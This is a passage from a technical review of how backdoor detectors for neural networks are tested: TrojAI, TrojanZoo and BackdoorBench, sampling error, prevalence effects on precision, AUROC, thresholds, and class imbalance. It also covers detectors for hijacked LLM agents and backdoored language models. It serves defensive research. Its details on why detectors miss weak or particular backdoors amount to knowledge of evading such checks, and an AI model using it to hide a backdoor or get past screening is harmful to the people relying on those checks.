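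Discarding the failures also has a drawback, because it changes which attacks are in the test. In one experiment by Pang and colleagues, a faint 7 × 7 trigger on images from ten ImageNet classes gave six attacks an ASR between 11% and 12%, and a seventh an ASR of 96.6%. Any reasonable cut-off would leave only the seventh attack in that test.

The harder cases are backdoors that work some of the time. With a cut-off c, the published true positive rate (TPR) is

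TPR = Pr[ flagged | backdoored and ASR ≥ c ]

which can differ a lot from the rate for all backdoored networks. Suppose that 60 of 100 backdoored networks have an ASR above 95%, and a detector catches 57 of those and 16 of the other 40. Its published TPR is 95% if the testers discard the 40, and 73% if they keep them.

A network discarded for a low attack success rate (ASR) may still be useful to an attacker. If a trigger works 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about systems that meet a trigger many times, and suggest that weaker backdoors may also leave fainter traces for a detector to find. TrojAI's cut-offs were sometimes strict, and one language-model round required an ASR above 95% for every trigger in a network. Across all its rounds, the programme included 19,264 networks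 in its datasets and left out another 28,235, some because they missed the criteria and others because they were surplus.

### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. It began work in 2020, and a second phase, begun in 2022, added backdoor removal and more kinds of model. Contracted research teams built the detectors. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several other laboratories built the networks and ran the tests. The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished network from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it.

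Each round had three sets of networks. The training set was public, so teams could build and tune their detectors on it, much as entrants did in the Trojan Detection Challenge. NIST kept the test set on its own computers during the round and used it to score detectors for a public leaderboard. NIST also kept a holdout set, at first to check whether teams had overfitted the test set. Overfitting was a real risk because a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and keep whatever changes raised its score.

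Teams packaged each detector with all its software in a single file, called a container, and sent it to NIST. NIST's server ran the container in a virtual machine with no internet access and returned the scores. Under this arrangement, called sequestered execution, teams did not receive the hidden networks while a round was being scored, so they could not study them by hand to spot the triggers. Research code also had to run without its authors there to fix it.

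The table gives the number of networks in each image-classification round that tested detectors.

| Round | Training set | Test set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (August 2020) | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 11 (September 2022) | 288 | 216 | 216 |

The programme deliberately shrank the training sets to favour detectors that need few labelled examples. In some later rounds on other kinds of model, teams got only one clean and one backdoored network. Having few examples is closer to a buyer's position, but the change in training set size makes rounds harder to compare. A method that learns from examples could do worse in round 11 than in round 4 simply because it had fewer than a third as many networks to learn from.

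Early rounds used cross-entropy as the main score, and the programme later replaced it with AUROC. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer, so lower scores are better. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.693, and the pass mark was half of that, 0.3465.

NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five submissions that had passed on the test set. On the holdout set, three passed again, with scores of 0.225, 0.233 and 0.281, and two failed, with scores of 0.399 and 0.414. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set and announced that it would publish both hidden sets.

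These scores are imprecise because there were only 100 holdout networks. NIST gives 95% confidence figures of 0.08 to 0.13. If these are margins on either side, only the best two submissions were clearly below the pass mark. The two failures could have been bad luck. Some decline was likely anyway, since NIST chose these submissions for having passed once, which can happen partly by luck.

### Overfitting within and between rounds

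For the final report, TrojAI staff ran the round 4 detectors on the round's training set and its two hidden sets, test and holdout. Across the teams whose results Reese and colleagues plotted, detectors often did better on the training networks than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. Teams had therefore overfitted the public training networks to some extent, but there was no sign that they had also overfitted the test set through repeated submissions. The clearest example was the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers. After a poor first attempt, its next three submissions did very well on the training set and badly on both hidden sets. The following submission did worse on the training set but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round.

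The staff also ran detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on networks from the other two, and performance usually dropped. Detectors from the team ARM-UCSD did well in round 3 but poorly on networks from rounds 2 and 4. TrinitySRITrojAI's detectors did well in round 4 but did not do as well on networks from rounds 2 and 3.

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved over time, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 networks and reasonably well on round 3 networks. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. However, the training sets from rounds 2 and 3 were already public and the team could have used them, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. A buyer needs a detector that works on networks created after the detector was built, and no team's round 2 or round 3 detectors did well on round 4 networks.

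NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Which networks the detectors got wrong

The final report also examines which properties of a network made detectors fail. For each detector with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, TrojAI staff trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a network's properties, to reproduce the detector's results. They then calculated how much each property shifted the tree's prediction on average.

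Round 4 had 14 such detectors, from two teams.

| Property of the network | Average shift in detection accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.5 |
| Background images | 0.9 |
| Simulated fog in the images | 2.4 |
| Simulated rain in the images | 3.7 |
| Number of classes | 5.4 |
| Share of the data with the first trigger | 8.4 |

The method measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so the directions are less certain. Reese and colleagues first say that detection is harder when more of the data contains the trigger, but their conclusions list low trigger fractions among the difficult cases. One of the two teams also seemed to have trouble with networks that had few classes, and the other with networks that had many. The staff estimated that varying the properties they could control would produce about 900 million different networks, and they had results for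 about 300.

Round 11 had a better-balanced design and 96 qualifying detectors from six teams, with an average AUROC of 0.924. The detectors' accuracy on backdoored networks was more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was an Instagram filter. The mask comparison in Neural Cleanse would suggest the opposite, since a filter changes every pixel. Some of the teams' methods may respond to the larger change that a filter makes in the network. In round 4, backdoored networks with lower accuracy on triggered images were harder to detect, but in round 11, higher accuracy on clean and triggered images made detection harder. These conflicting results leave it unclear whether discarding weak backdoors makes a test easier.

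Architecture made little difference to the average in either round, but it affected individual teams' results. Perspecta-IUB's detectors classified 95% of ResNet-50 networks and 67% of MobileNet v2 networks correctly, while TrinitySRITrojAI's classified 83% and 84% correctly. If the test set had contained only one of these architectures, the choice would have determined which team scored higher.

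These results describe only detectors that had already done well. The conditions that defeated the weaker submissions may have been different.

### TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

TrojAI kept its attacks secret from the teams. Pang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to learn which attacks a given detector misses. They add that a fixed set of networks does not allow for attacks designed against a particular detector. Their platform, TrojanZoo, has eight named attacks and 14 defences, and anyone can add more.

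In the TrojanZoo experiments, Pang and colleagues tested how well two input-level methods detect triggered images at a false positive rate of 5%. STRIP found 7% of images with BadNets triggers, barely more than its false positive rate, but 99% of those from IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the network together. NEO, which looks for a region of the image that changes the prediction when covered, found 29% of the triggered images from each attack.

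Model-level results are reported as an average anomaly index for each attack. Neural Cleanse flags a network when its index exceeds 2. The index averaged 3.08 on BadNets networks and 1.66 on IMC networks, so Neural Cleanse tended to miss IMC, the attack that STRIP caught best.

A detector can miss many backdoored networks even when their average index is above the detection threshold. On the Latent Backdoor attack, which is built to survive later fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse's index averaged 2.12 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the values were roughly normal, about a quarter of those networks would fall below the threshold and pass as clean. The average over backdoored networks also gives no information about false alarms.

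Other TrojanZoo experiments test removal methods, which try to weaken any backdoor in a network without first checking whether it has one. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that clean images rarely use, then retrains the network briefly. It lowered the ASR by 83 points for BadNets but only 27 for IMC, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Retraining the network to resist adversarial examples lowered the ASR by at least 83 points for every attack, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 11 points.

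BackdoorBench is almost entirely about removing backdoors. Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks at five poisoning rates on five architectures and four datasets, which gives 800 combinations of attack and training conditions. They ran each combination once with each of nine defences and once with no defence, for a total of 8,000 evaluations. They scored each resulting network on its accuracy on clean images, its ASR, and how often it gave triggered images their correct original label.

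The nine defences include Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, but the scores don't measure how well either one detects backdoors. If the attack success rate is still high after Neural Cleanse, the method may have missed the backdoor, or found it and failed to remove it. Every scored evaluation also starts with an attack, so there are no clean networks on which to count false alarms.

Wu and colleagues report one detection result at the dataset level. A defence called anti-backdoor learning sets aside the training images that a network learns fastest, since these are likely to be poisoned. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it set aside were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, but all 500 were at 10%.

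| | TrojAI image rounds | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 to 288 networks per test set | 10 backdoored networks per attack and setting | 800 combinations of attack and training conditions |
| Detection scores | Cross-entropy and AUROC for networks | TPR at 5% FPR for images; average anomaly index for networks | None for networks |
| Removal scores | Only in separate rounds | Drop in ASR; loss of accuracy | ASR and accuracy after the defence |

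### Sampling error in small test sets

A detector that catches ten out of ten backdoored networks has a measured TPR of 100%, but a less reliable detector could easily get the same result. If the true TPR is p and the networks are an independent random sample, the chance of catching all n of them is pⁿ. The exact 95% confidence interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When there are no misses, its lower end is the value of p for which

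pⁿ = 0.025

For n = 10, this gives p = 0.025^(1/10), or about 0.69, so the interval runs from 69% to 100%. By the same calculation, a detector that flags none of ten clean networks could have a true FPR as high as 31%.

| Networks of each kind | Lower end for TPR after no misses | Upper end for FPR after no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
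| 144 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 368 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The 144 row corresponds roughly to TrojAI's largest image test sets, which had 288 networks, about half of them backdoored. Showing that the FPR is at most 1% requires testing 368 clean networks with no false alarms. Training that many would take 1,840 to 3,680 processor-hours, at TrojAI's rate of 5 to 10 per network.

The intervals are wider when results are split by attack. In the invented example from the first section, a detector caught 45 of 50 backdoored networks, so the interval for its TPR is 78% to 97%. It missed all five networks with warping triggers. That result is consistent with a true detection rate for warping of up to 52%, so we cannot tell from this test whether the detector never catches such networks or catches about half of them.

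Small test sets also rank detectors unreliably. Suppose one detector catches all ten backdoored networks and another catches eight of the same ten. They disagree on two networks, and the first is right about both. Even if the detectors were equally good, one of them would be right about both networks half the time.

### Why repeated runs don't add networks

Many detectors start from random values, so running one again with a new seed can change its result. Researchers sometimes run a detector several times on the same networks and average the results. This reduces the effect of the randomness but doesn't add networks to the test set.

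Let pⱼ be the chance that the detector flags backdoored network j, taken over its own seeds. With n networks and r independent runs on each, the variance of the measured TPR is

Var(pⱼ)/n + E[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]/(nr)

The first term comes from differences between networks and the second from the detector's randomness. More runs per network shrink only the second term. If the detector always gives the same verdict on a given network, the second term is zero, and ten runs on each of ten networks provide no more information than one run on each. If all 100 verdicts are correct, treating them as independent would raise the lower end of the interval from 69% to 96%.

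The sensitivity results for round 11 have a similar problem. Reese and colleagues report an average accuracy of 76.2%, plus or minus 1.6 points, on networks with fewer than 15 classes, and 86.9% on networks with more. A margin of 1.6 points implies about 2,800 separate verdicts, which 96 detectors would produce from only about 29 networks. The final report's table for an object-detection round uses the same way of counting. Its "model count" column adds up to 10,077 for each property that covers the whole test set, although there were only 144 networks and 70 detectors.

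Detectors from one team often share most of their code and are likely to fail on the same networks. If all 96 detectors had made identical mistakes, the margin for 29 networks would be about 15.5 points, which is larger than the gap between the two groups. The detectors did differ, so the correct margin is between 1.6 and 15.5 points.

New networks can also be less independent than they look. Ten networks trained with different seeds but the same trigger, target class and architecture are ten observations of one attack setting. They show how much the result depends on the seed, and the 69% lower limit applies only to other networks made the same way.

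## How the share of backdoored models changes the score

A detector's score depends on both the number of backdoored networks in the test set and their proportion, called the prevalence, π. A test set of 50 backdoored and 150 clean networks has a prevalence of 0.25. A detector's accuracy can differ greatly between two test sets that contain the same kinds of network in different proportions.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

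Suppose a test set has N networks. There are πN backdoored networks, and the detector is right about a share of them equal to its true positive rate (TPR). There are (1 − π)N clean networks, and the detector is right about a share equal to one minus its false positive rate (FPR). Adding up the correct verdicts and dividing by N gives

accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)

As the share of backdoored models, π, rises from 0 to 1, accuracy changes linearly from 1 − FPR to TPR. The further apart those two values are, the more the balance of the test set affects accuracy, and if they are equal it has no effect.

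A hypothetical detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 40% would miss almost no backdoored networks but would also flag two in five clean ones.

| Test set | π | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging everything | Share of flagged networks with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored, 100 clean | 0.5 | 79.5% | 50% | 71.2% |
| 200 backdoored, 20 clean | 0.909 | 95.5% | 90.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 backdoored, 9,900 clean | 0.01 | 60.4% | 1% | 2.4% |

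The middle row could be a test of ten attacks, with 20 backdoored networks for each attack and a single set of 20 clean ones. The detector correctly classifies 198 of the 200 backdoored networks and 12 of the 20 clean ones, or 210 of 220 in total. Its accuracy is 95.5%, only 4.5 points higher than flagging every network would achieve.

In the last row, the detector flags 99 backdoored networks and 3,960 clean ones. Anyone who investigated every alarm would have to examine 41 networks for each backdoor found. On that test set, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

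### Adding attacks without adding clean networks

An imbalance like the one in the middle row can arise easily. Researchers who want to show that a detector works against many attacks have to train a new group of networks for each attack. Clean networks have no trigger, so the same group can serve for every attack, and reusing it saves a lot of computing time. With k attacks and groups of equal size,

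π = k / (k + 1)

accuracy = (k · TPR + 1 − FPR) / (k + 1)

where the TPR is the average over the attacks. Each added attack reduces the weight of false alarms. The next table compares the detector above with a second invented one, which has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

| Attacks | π | TPR 99%, FPR 40% | TPR 90%, FPR 5% | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 79.5% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
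| 3 | 0.75 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 91.2% | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 95.5% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

The detector with few false alarms is 13 points ahead with one attack but five points behind with ten, when it scores slightly lower than flagging every model. The detectors themselves are unchanged, and each detects the added attacks at the same rate as the first.

The small clean group also gives an imprecise estimate of the FPR. Eight false alarms among 20 clean networks are consistent with a true FPR from 19% to 64%. This uncertainty barely affects the pooled accuracy, because only one eleventh of the test set is clean.

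### An object-detection test with 18 clean models per setting

A recent test set has this structure, although the problem doesn't affect its scores. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests DistScan, a method that compares how often a model predicts each class with how often that class occurs in the training data. The models tested locate and label objects in photographs. For each of the four combinations of two datasets and two architectures, the researchers trained 18 clean models and 54 backdoored ones, 18 for each of three attacks. The attacks made the models mislabel objects, overlook them, or report objects that weren't there.

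DistScan's headline accuracy of 96.99% is the mean of 12 accuracies, one per setting, each computed on 18 backdoored and 18 clean models. This even split follows from the results of two rival methods. ODSCAN flagged no models and had an accuracy of 50% in all 12 settings. In one setting, MIA had a TPR of 83.33% and an FPR of 66.67%, and its accuracy was 58.33%, halfway between its TPR and its true negative rate of 33.33%. The full collection is 75% backdoored, with 216 backdoored models and 72 clean ones, so if the researchers had pooled all the verdicts, flagging every model would score 75% and flagging none would score 25%.

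Scoring each attack separately gives both kinds of error equal weight, but it doesn't add any clean models. Each clean model counts three times in the overall average, once for each attack. DistScan raised no false alarms in 11 of the 12 settings, but zero false alarms on 18 clean models is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 18.5%.

The choice of threshold also favoured the methods under test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the test models, and they appear to have done so separately for each attack. In one combination, DistScan's FPR was 5.56% for one attack and zero for the other two. The clean models were the same for all three attacks, so a single threshold would have given the same FPR each time. A user who doesn't know which attack to expect can't set a separate threshold for each one. The researchers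 also tested thresholds chosen from clean models alone, which is closer to a user's situation.

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) used a design that needs more networks. It tested a detector that sees only the label a network gives to each image. For each of four attacks, it used 60 backdoored networks and a separate set of 60 clean ones, which makes 240 of each kind per dataset. The prevalence is therefore 50% whether or not the results are pooled.

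### Scores that depend on prevalence

Precision, shown in the last column of the first table, is the share of flagged networks that have a backdoor. Users can judge from it how seriously to take an alarm. The next table gives the formulas for precision and the other common scores. Its last column gives the best score that someone could expect without examining the networks, for example by flagging all of them or ranking them at random.

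| Score | Definition | Depends on π? | Best score without examining the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | π · TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR) | Yes | The larger of π and 1 − π |
| Precision | π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR) | Yes | π |
| F1 | 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR) | Yes | 2π / (1 + π) |
| Average precision | Mean of the precision measured at each backdoored network in the ranking | Yes | About π |
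| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | No | 50% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random backdoored network scores above a random clean one, counting ties as half | No | 0.5 |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | TPR at the threshold that flags a chosen share of clean networks, such as 1% | No | The chosen FPR |

F1 combines precision and TPR into one number that is low if either is low. It leaves out clean networks that the detector correctly labels as clean. On the three test sets in the first table, the detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 40% has F1 scores of 82.8%, 97.5% and 4.8%. Its balanced accuracy is 79.5% on all three.

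Average precision and AUROC both use the whole ranking of networks by suspicion score, so neither needs a threshold, but only average precision depends on the share of backdoored networks. Suppose a detector ranks four networks, from most to least suspicious, as backdoored, clean, backdoored, clean. Precision is 1 at the first backdoored network and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is their mean, 0.83. AUROC is 0.75, because the backdoored network has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. Now replace each clean network with three clean networks that have its score. Precision at the second backdoored network falls to 2/5, which lowers average precision to 0.70. AUROC is still 0.75, because the backdoored network scores higher in nine of the 12 pairs.

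Scores that don't depend on prevalence can still depend on which attacks and which kinds of clean network the test set contains.

### Precision when backdoors are rare

The formula for precision is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

When π is small, a tenfold fall in prevalence reduces the odds about tenfold. A detector with the same TPR then needs an FPR about ten times lower to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 hypothetical interactions, 1% of them attacks. A defence that stops 90% of the attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.6%. If only 0.1% of the interactions are attacks, a defence that still stops 90% of them can interrupt only 0.1% of legitimate interactions to reach almost the same precision, 47.4%.

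Precision also depends on π in input-level detection, where π is the share of images that carry a trigger. *TED-LaST* (2025) mainly reports precision and F1, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean inputs, a rate it describes as acceptable in practice. At that FPR, a detector that caught every triggered image would have a precision of 95.2% if half of the images had triggers, 16.8% if one in 100 did, and 2.0% if one in 1,000 did.

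*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in a related task, detecting attacks that hijack AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks). One detector had a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. When 0.1% of cases were attacks, the calculated precision was 0.4%.

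The same paper found that precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on prevalence, because some detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. The FPR of a backdoor detector is likewise an average over the clean networks in the test. Using it to calculate precision at another prevalence assumes that the clean networks a user checks are similar to the ones in the test.

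Guo and colleagues' results show that accuracy can be a poor guide to precision. The table gives their detector's results over all four attacks. They counted a backdoored network as detected only if the detector identified the target class and flagged no other. The last column is calculated from their rates.

| Dataset | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Precision at π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 4.6% | 93.5% | 17% |
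| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 28% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 54% |

The accuracies on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet differ by less than one point, but precision is almost twice as high on Tiny ImageNet. The difference in precision comes from six false alarms on CIFAR-100 and two on Tiny ImageNet, each out of 240 clean networks. Even a test of this size can't measure precision at low prevalence very accurately.

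### Detectors with equal AUROC

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest suspicion score to the lowest. Because the area combines all thresholds, two detectors can have the same AUROC but behave very differently at the threshold a user needs.

Suppose detector A gives 80% of backdoored networks a higher score than any clean network. It can't recognise the other 20%, so their scores are spread out like those of clean networks. Detector B gives 80% of clean networks a lower score than any backdoored network. The other 20% of clean networks look backdoored to it, and their scores are spread out like those of backdoored networks. For either detector,

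AUROC = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 80.2% | 5% |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 75% | 19% |
| Average precision at π = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Average precision at π = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Suppose a company screens 10,000 networks, 100 of which have a backdoor, and can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%. Each detector would wrongly flag 99 clean networks, but A would find 80 of the backdoors and B would find 5. If the company instead has to catch at least 95% of backdoors, B is much better, because A would flag three quarters of the clean networks.

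Reporting a second score helps to distinguish such detectors. According to its rules page, *Tracks*, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge ranked detectors by AUROC and broke ties by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is essentially average precision. It also reported the FPR at a TPR of 95%. Half of the networks in each set had a backdoor. At that balance, detectors A and B differ by about 0.1 in average precision, much less than at a prevalence of 1%.

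The TPR at 1% FPR would show the difference more directly, but measuring it takes many clean networks. With 18 clean networks, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 5.6%.

### Cross-entropy in TrojAI

TrojAI's first metric, cross-entropy, also needs no threshold, but it depends on the probabilities a detector gives, not just their order. A detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 70.7% on every network scores about 0.3465, the pass mark in round 1.

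Cross-entropy measures both how well a detector separates clean from backdoored networks and how well calibrated its probabilities are. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the networks that it gives an 80% chance of having a backdoor do have one. The following invented results are for 100 networks, half of them backdoored, with any errors split evenly between the clean and backdoored ones.

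| Probability the detector gives its own verdict | Correct verdicts | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Below 0.3465? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.357 | No |
| 99% | 90 | 0.90 | 0.470 | No |
| 90% | 90 | 0.90 | 0.325 | Yes |

The detector that makes no mistakes fails because its probabilities are too close to 50%. A detector with ten mistakes fails if it assigns its verdicts 99% probability and passes if it assigns them 90%, although the verdicts are the same. Reese and colleagues report that early TrojAI detectors were often right at a 50% threshold but were poorly calibrated. Teams spent significant time on calibration and learned to clip extreme probabilities to avoid large penalties. The programme switched to AUROC so that scores would measure how well a detector distinguished clean from backdoored networks.

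AUROC and cross-entropy agreed fairly well in the holdout test for round 1. According to NIST, the three submissions that passed had AUROCs of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.92, and the two that failed both had about 0.895. Between the weakest passing submission and the better failing one, the AUROC fell by only 0.025, while the cross-entropy rose from 0.281 to 0.399. Poor calibration may explain some of that rise, but 100 networks are too few to tell.

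There is still a case for cross-entropy. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) report both metrics in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* and call cross-entropy strictly more difficult because it captures calibration as well as accuracy. A reliable probability would also be more useful than a rank to someone deciding whether to use a particular network.

However, a probability is calibrated for a particular prevalence. If a detector gives well-calibrated probabilities on an evenly split test set, the correct odds at another prevalence are

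new odds = old odds × π / (1 − π)

A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of networks have a backdoor, rather than half, those odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Teams that calibrated their detectors on sets where half the networks had backdoors therefore produced probabilities that a buyer would have to correct, using a prevalence the buyer probably doesn't know.

### The threshold that AUROC leaves out

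AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A user with one suspect network has nothing to rank it against and needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide.

One way to set the threshold is to score m clean networks and use the highest score. If the next clean network comes from the same source, each of the m + 1 networks is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is therefore 1/(m + 1), ignoring ties. This is 50% with one clean network, about 5% with 18 and 1% with 99.

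*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, set its thresholds this way. For one family of models, it based the threshold on a single clean model. It found no false alarms in that family, but by the calculation above, a threshold based on one clean model would have an average FPR of 50%.

The clean networks used to set the threshold also have to resemble the ones the detector will examine. In another test in the same study, two of six clean models scored 5% and 6% above the threshold because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The detector calculates its scores from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Rescaling those changes to the median size for clean models before scoring removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. AUROC might not have shown this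 problem, because it would still have been 1.0 if every backdoored model had scored higher than those two clean models.

The TPR at a given threshold can also be lower than intended. In the study of hijacked agents, the detector with an AUROC of 0.936 caught 68.2% of attacks in the test at a threshold meant to catch 80%.

AUROC can still reveal failures that accuracy at a single threshold doesn't. In the object-detection experiments, MIA had an accuracy of 50% against the attack that makes models report non-existent objects, the same as ODSCAN, which flagged no models. MIA's AUROC against that attack was 0.00, which means its scores separated backdoored models from clean ones but in the wrong direction, with every backdoored model scoring lower than every clean one. Reversing the scores would have worked for that attack but failed for others, such as the mislabelling attack, where MIA's AUROC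 was as high as 0.91.

### Whether an even split is neutral

Many test sets are half clean and half backdoored, including Guo and colleagues' networks, those in the Trojan Detection Challenge, and a TrojAI dataset of 200 image classifiers listed by NIST. An even split favours neither answer, but that doesn't necessarily make it a neutral choice.

One argument for an even split is comparability. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and guessing scores 50% in every study, so readers can compare accuracies without first working out each study's prevalence. An even split is also a fairly efficient use of training time. For a fixed total number of networks, balanced accuracy has the smallest sampling error when

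backdoored : clean = √(TPR(1 − TPR)) : √(FPR(1 − FPR))

For the invented detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the best split is 58% backdoored models, and an even split is almost as good. For the detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 40%, the best split is only 17% backdoored models, because its FPR is much harder to measure than its TPR.

With an even split, a reader can still use the TPR and FPR to calculate precision at any prevalence. This reweighting is better than discarding backdoored networks until the test set has a realistic balance. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that an earlier version of the study discarded attacks in this way, and the confidence interval for one detector's average precision was about 2.5 times as wide as with reweighting.

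The main argument against an even split is that it probably doesn't match real use. Someone who downloads networks from a public site presumably doesn't expect half of them to have a backdoor. A precision of 95% on an evenly split test set could give that person far too much confidence in an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that real base rates are rarely known exactly and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range.

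Equal weight for both errors is also a judgement about costs. Suppose a missed backdoor costs c times as much as a false alarm. The expected cost per network, measured in false alarms, is

π · c · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR

Balanced accuracy ranks detectors in the same order as this cost only when c = (1 − π)/π. At a prevalence of 1%, a missed backdoor then counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. That weighting could be reasonable for a network that recognises road signs in a car, but it is probably excessive for one that sorts holiday photographs.

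A test set's balance can therefore change which detector ranks higher. For every 10,000 networks at a prevalence of 1%, the detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 40% misses one backdoor and raises 3,960 false alarms. The detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% misses ten and raises 495. The first is the better choice only if a missed backdoor does more harm than 385 false alarms. An evenly split test ranks the second detector higher, and the test with ten attacks and one clean group ranks the first higher. Publishing the TPR, the FPR and the number of networks behind each would let users choose a detector based on their own prevalence and the harm each type of error would cause them.

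## Clean models that look backdoored

Some clean networks resemble backdoored ones, and a detector's false positive rate (FPR) depends on how many of these clean networks are in the test set. One possible cause of the resemblance is poor image-class balance, meaning that a classifier's training images are divided unevenly among its classes. People also use "class balance" for the proportion of clean to backdoored networks in the detector's test set, which is a separate property.

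CIFAR-10 is perfectly balanced, while GTSRB reflects how often each German traffic sign appears in the original recordings.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 43 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 39,209 |
| Images in the largest class | 5,000 | 2,250 |
| Images in the smallest class | 5,000 | 210 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest | 1 | 10.7 |

A network trained on far more images of one class than of any other tends to predict that class when an image is ambiguous. A small change may then move images into that class, which is the sign that detectors such as Neural Cleanse use to identify a backdoor's target class. A class with few training images tends to be harder to reach, because predicting it seldom lowers the training loss.

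Suppose a clean ten-class network has the same mask sizes as the earlier Neural Cleanse example, except for class 3. That class's mask size was 14 in the earlier example because of a backdoor, but here it is 60 because the class has many training images. Class 3's anomaly index is 2.9, above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the network.

Imbalance can also hide a real backdoor. Suppose class sizes vary gradually and the nine clean classes have mask sizes of 40, 55, 70 and so on up to 160. A target class with a mask size of 14 then has an index of only 1.4, down from 6.5 in the earlier example with more even mask sizes, because the typical distance from the median is much larger.

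### Experiments with imbalanced training data

Few experiments on backdoor detection deliberately vary image-class balance, and most of the evidence concerns poisoned images rather than whole networks. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that examines whole networks. For each class, the detector searches for the input that gives that class its largest lead over all other classes in the network's raw output scores. It treats an unusually large lead for one class as evidence of a backdoor.

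One test of the MM-BD detector used clean networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and a varying, larger number of truck images. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance became severe. Only the number of truck images varied, so the limit might be different for other classes.

Poisoning can unbalance the data. If an attacker relabels 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from other classes as the target class, that class doubles in size. A detector could then appear to find backdoors when it was only finding large classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested for this by training a backdoored network on a poisoned set with 4,000 images in every class. MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ against a threshold of 0.05.

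*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its detector for these networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, gave stable results as class imbalance increased. The paper treats imbalance ratios above two to one as impractical because they harm accuracy. That limit is too low for image classifiers in general. GTSRB has a ratio of almost 11 to one, yet the clean GTSRB network in the original Neural Cleanse experiments was 96.8% accurate.

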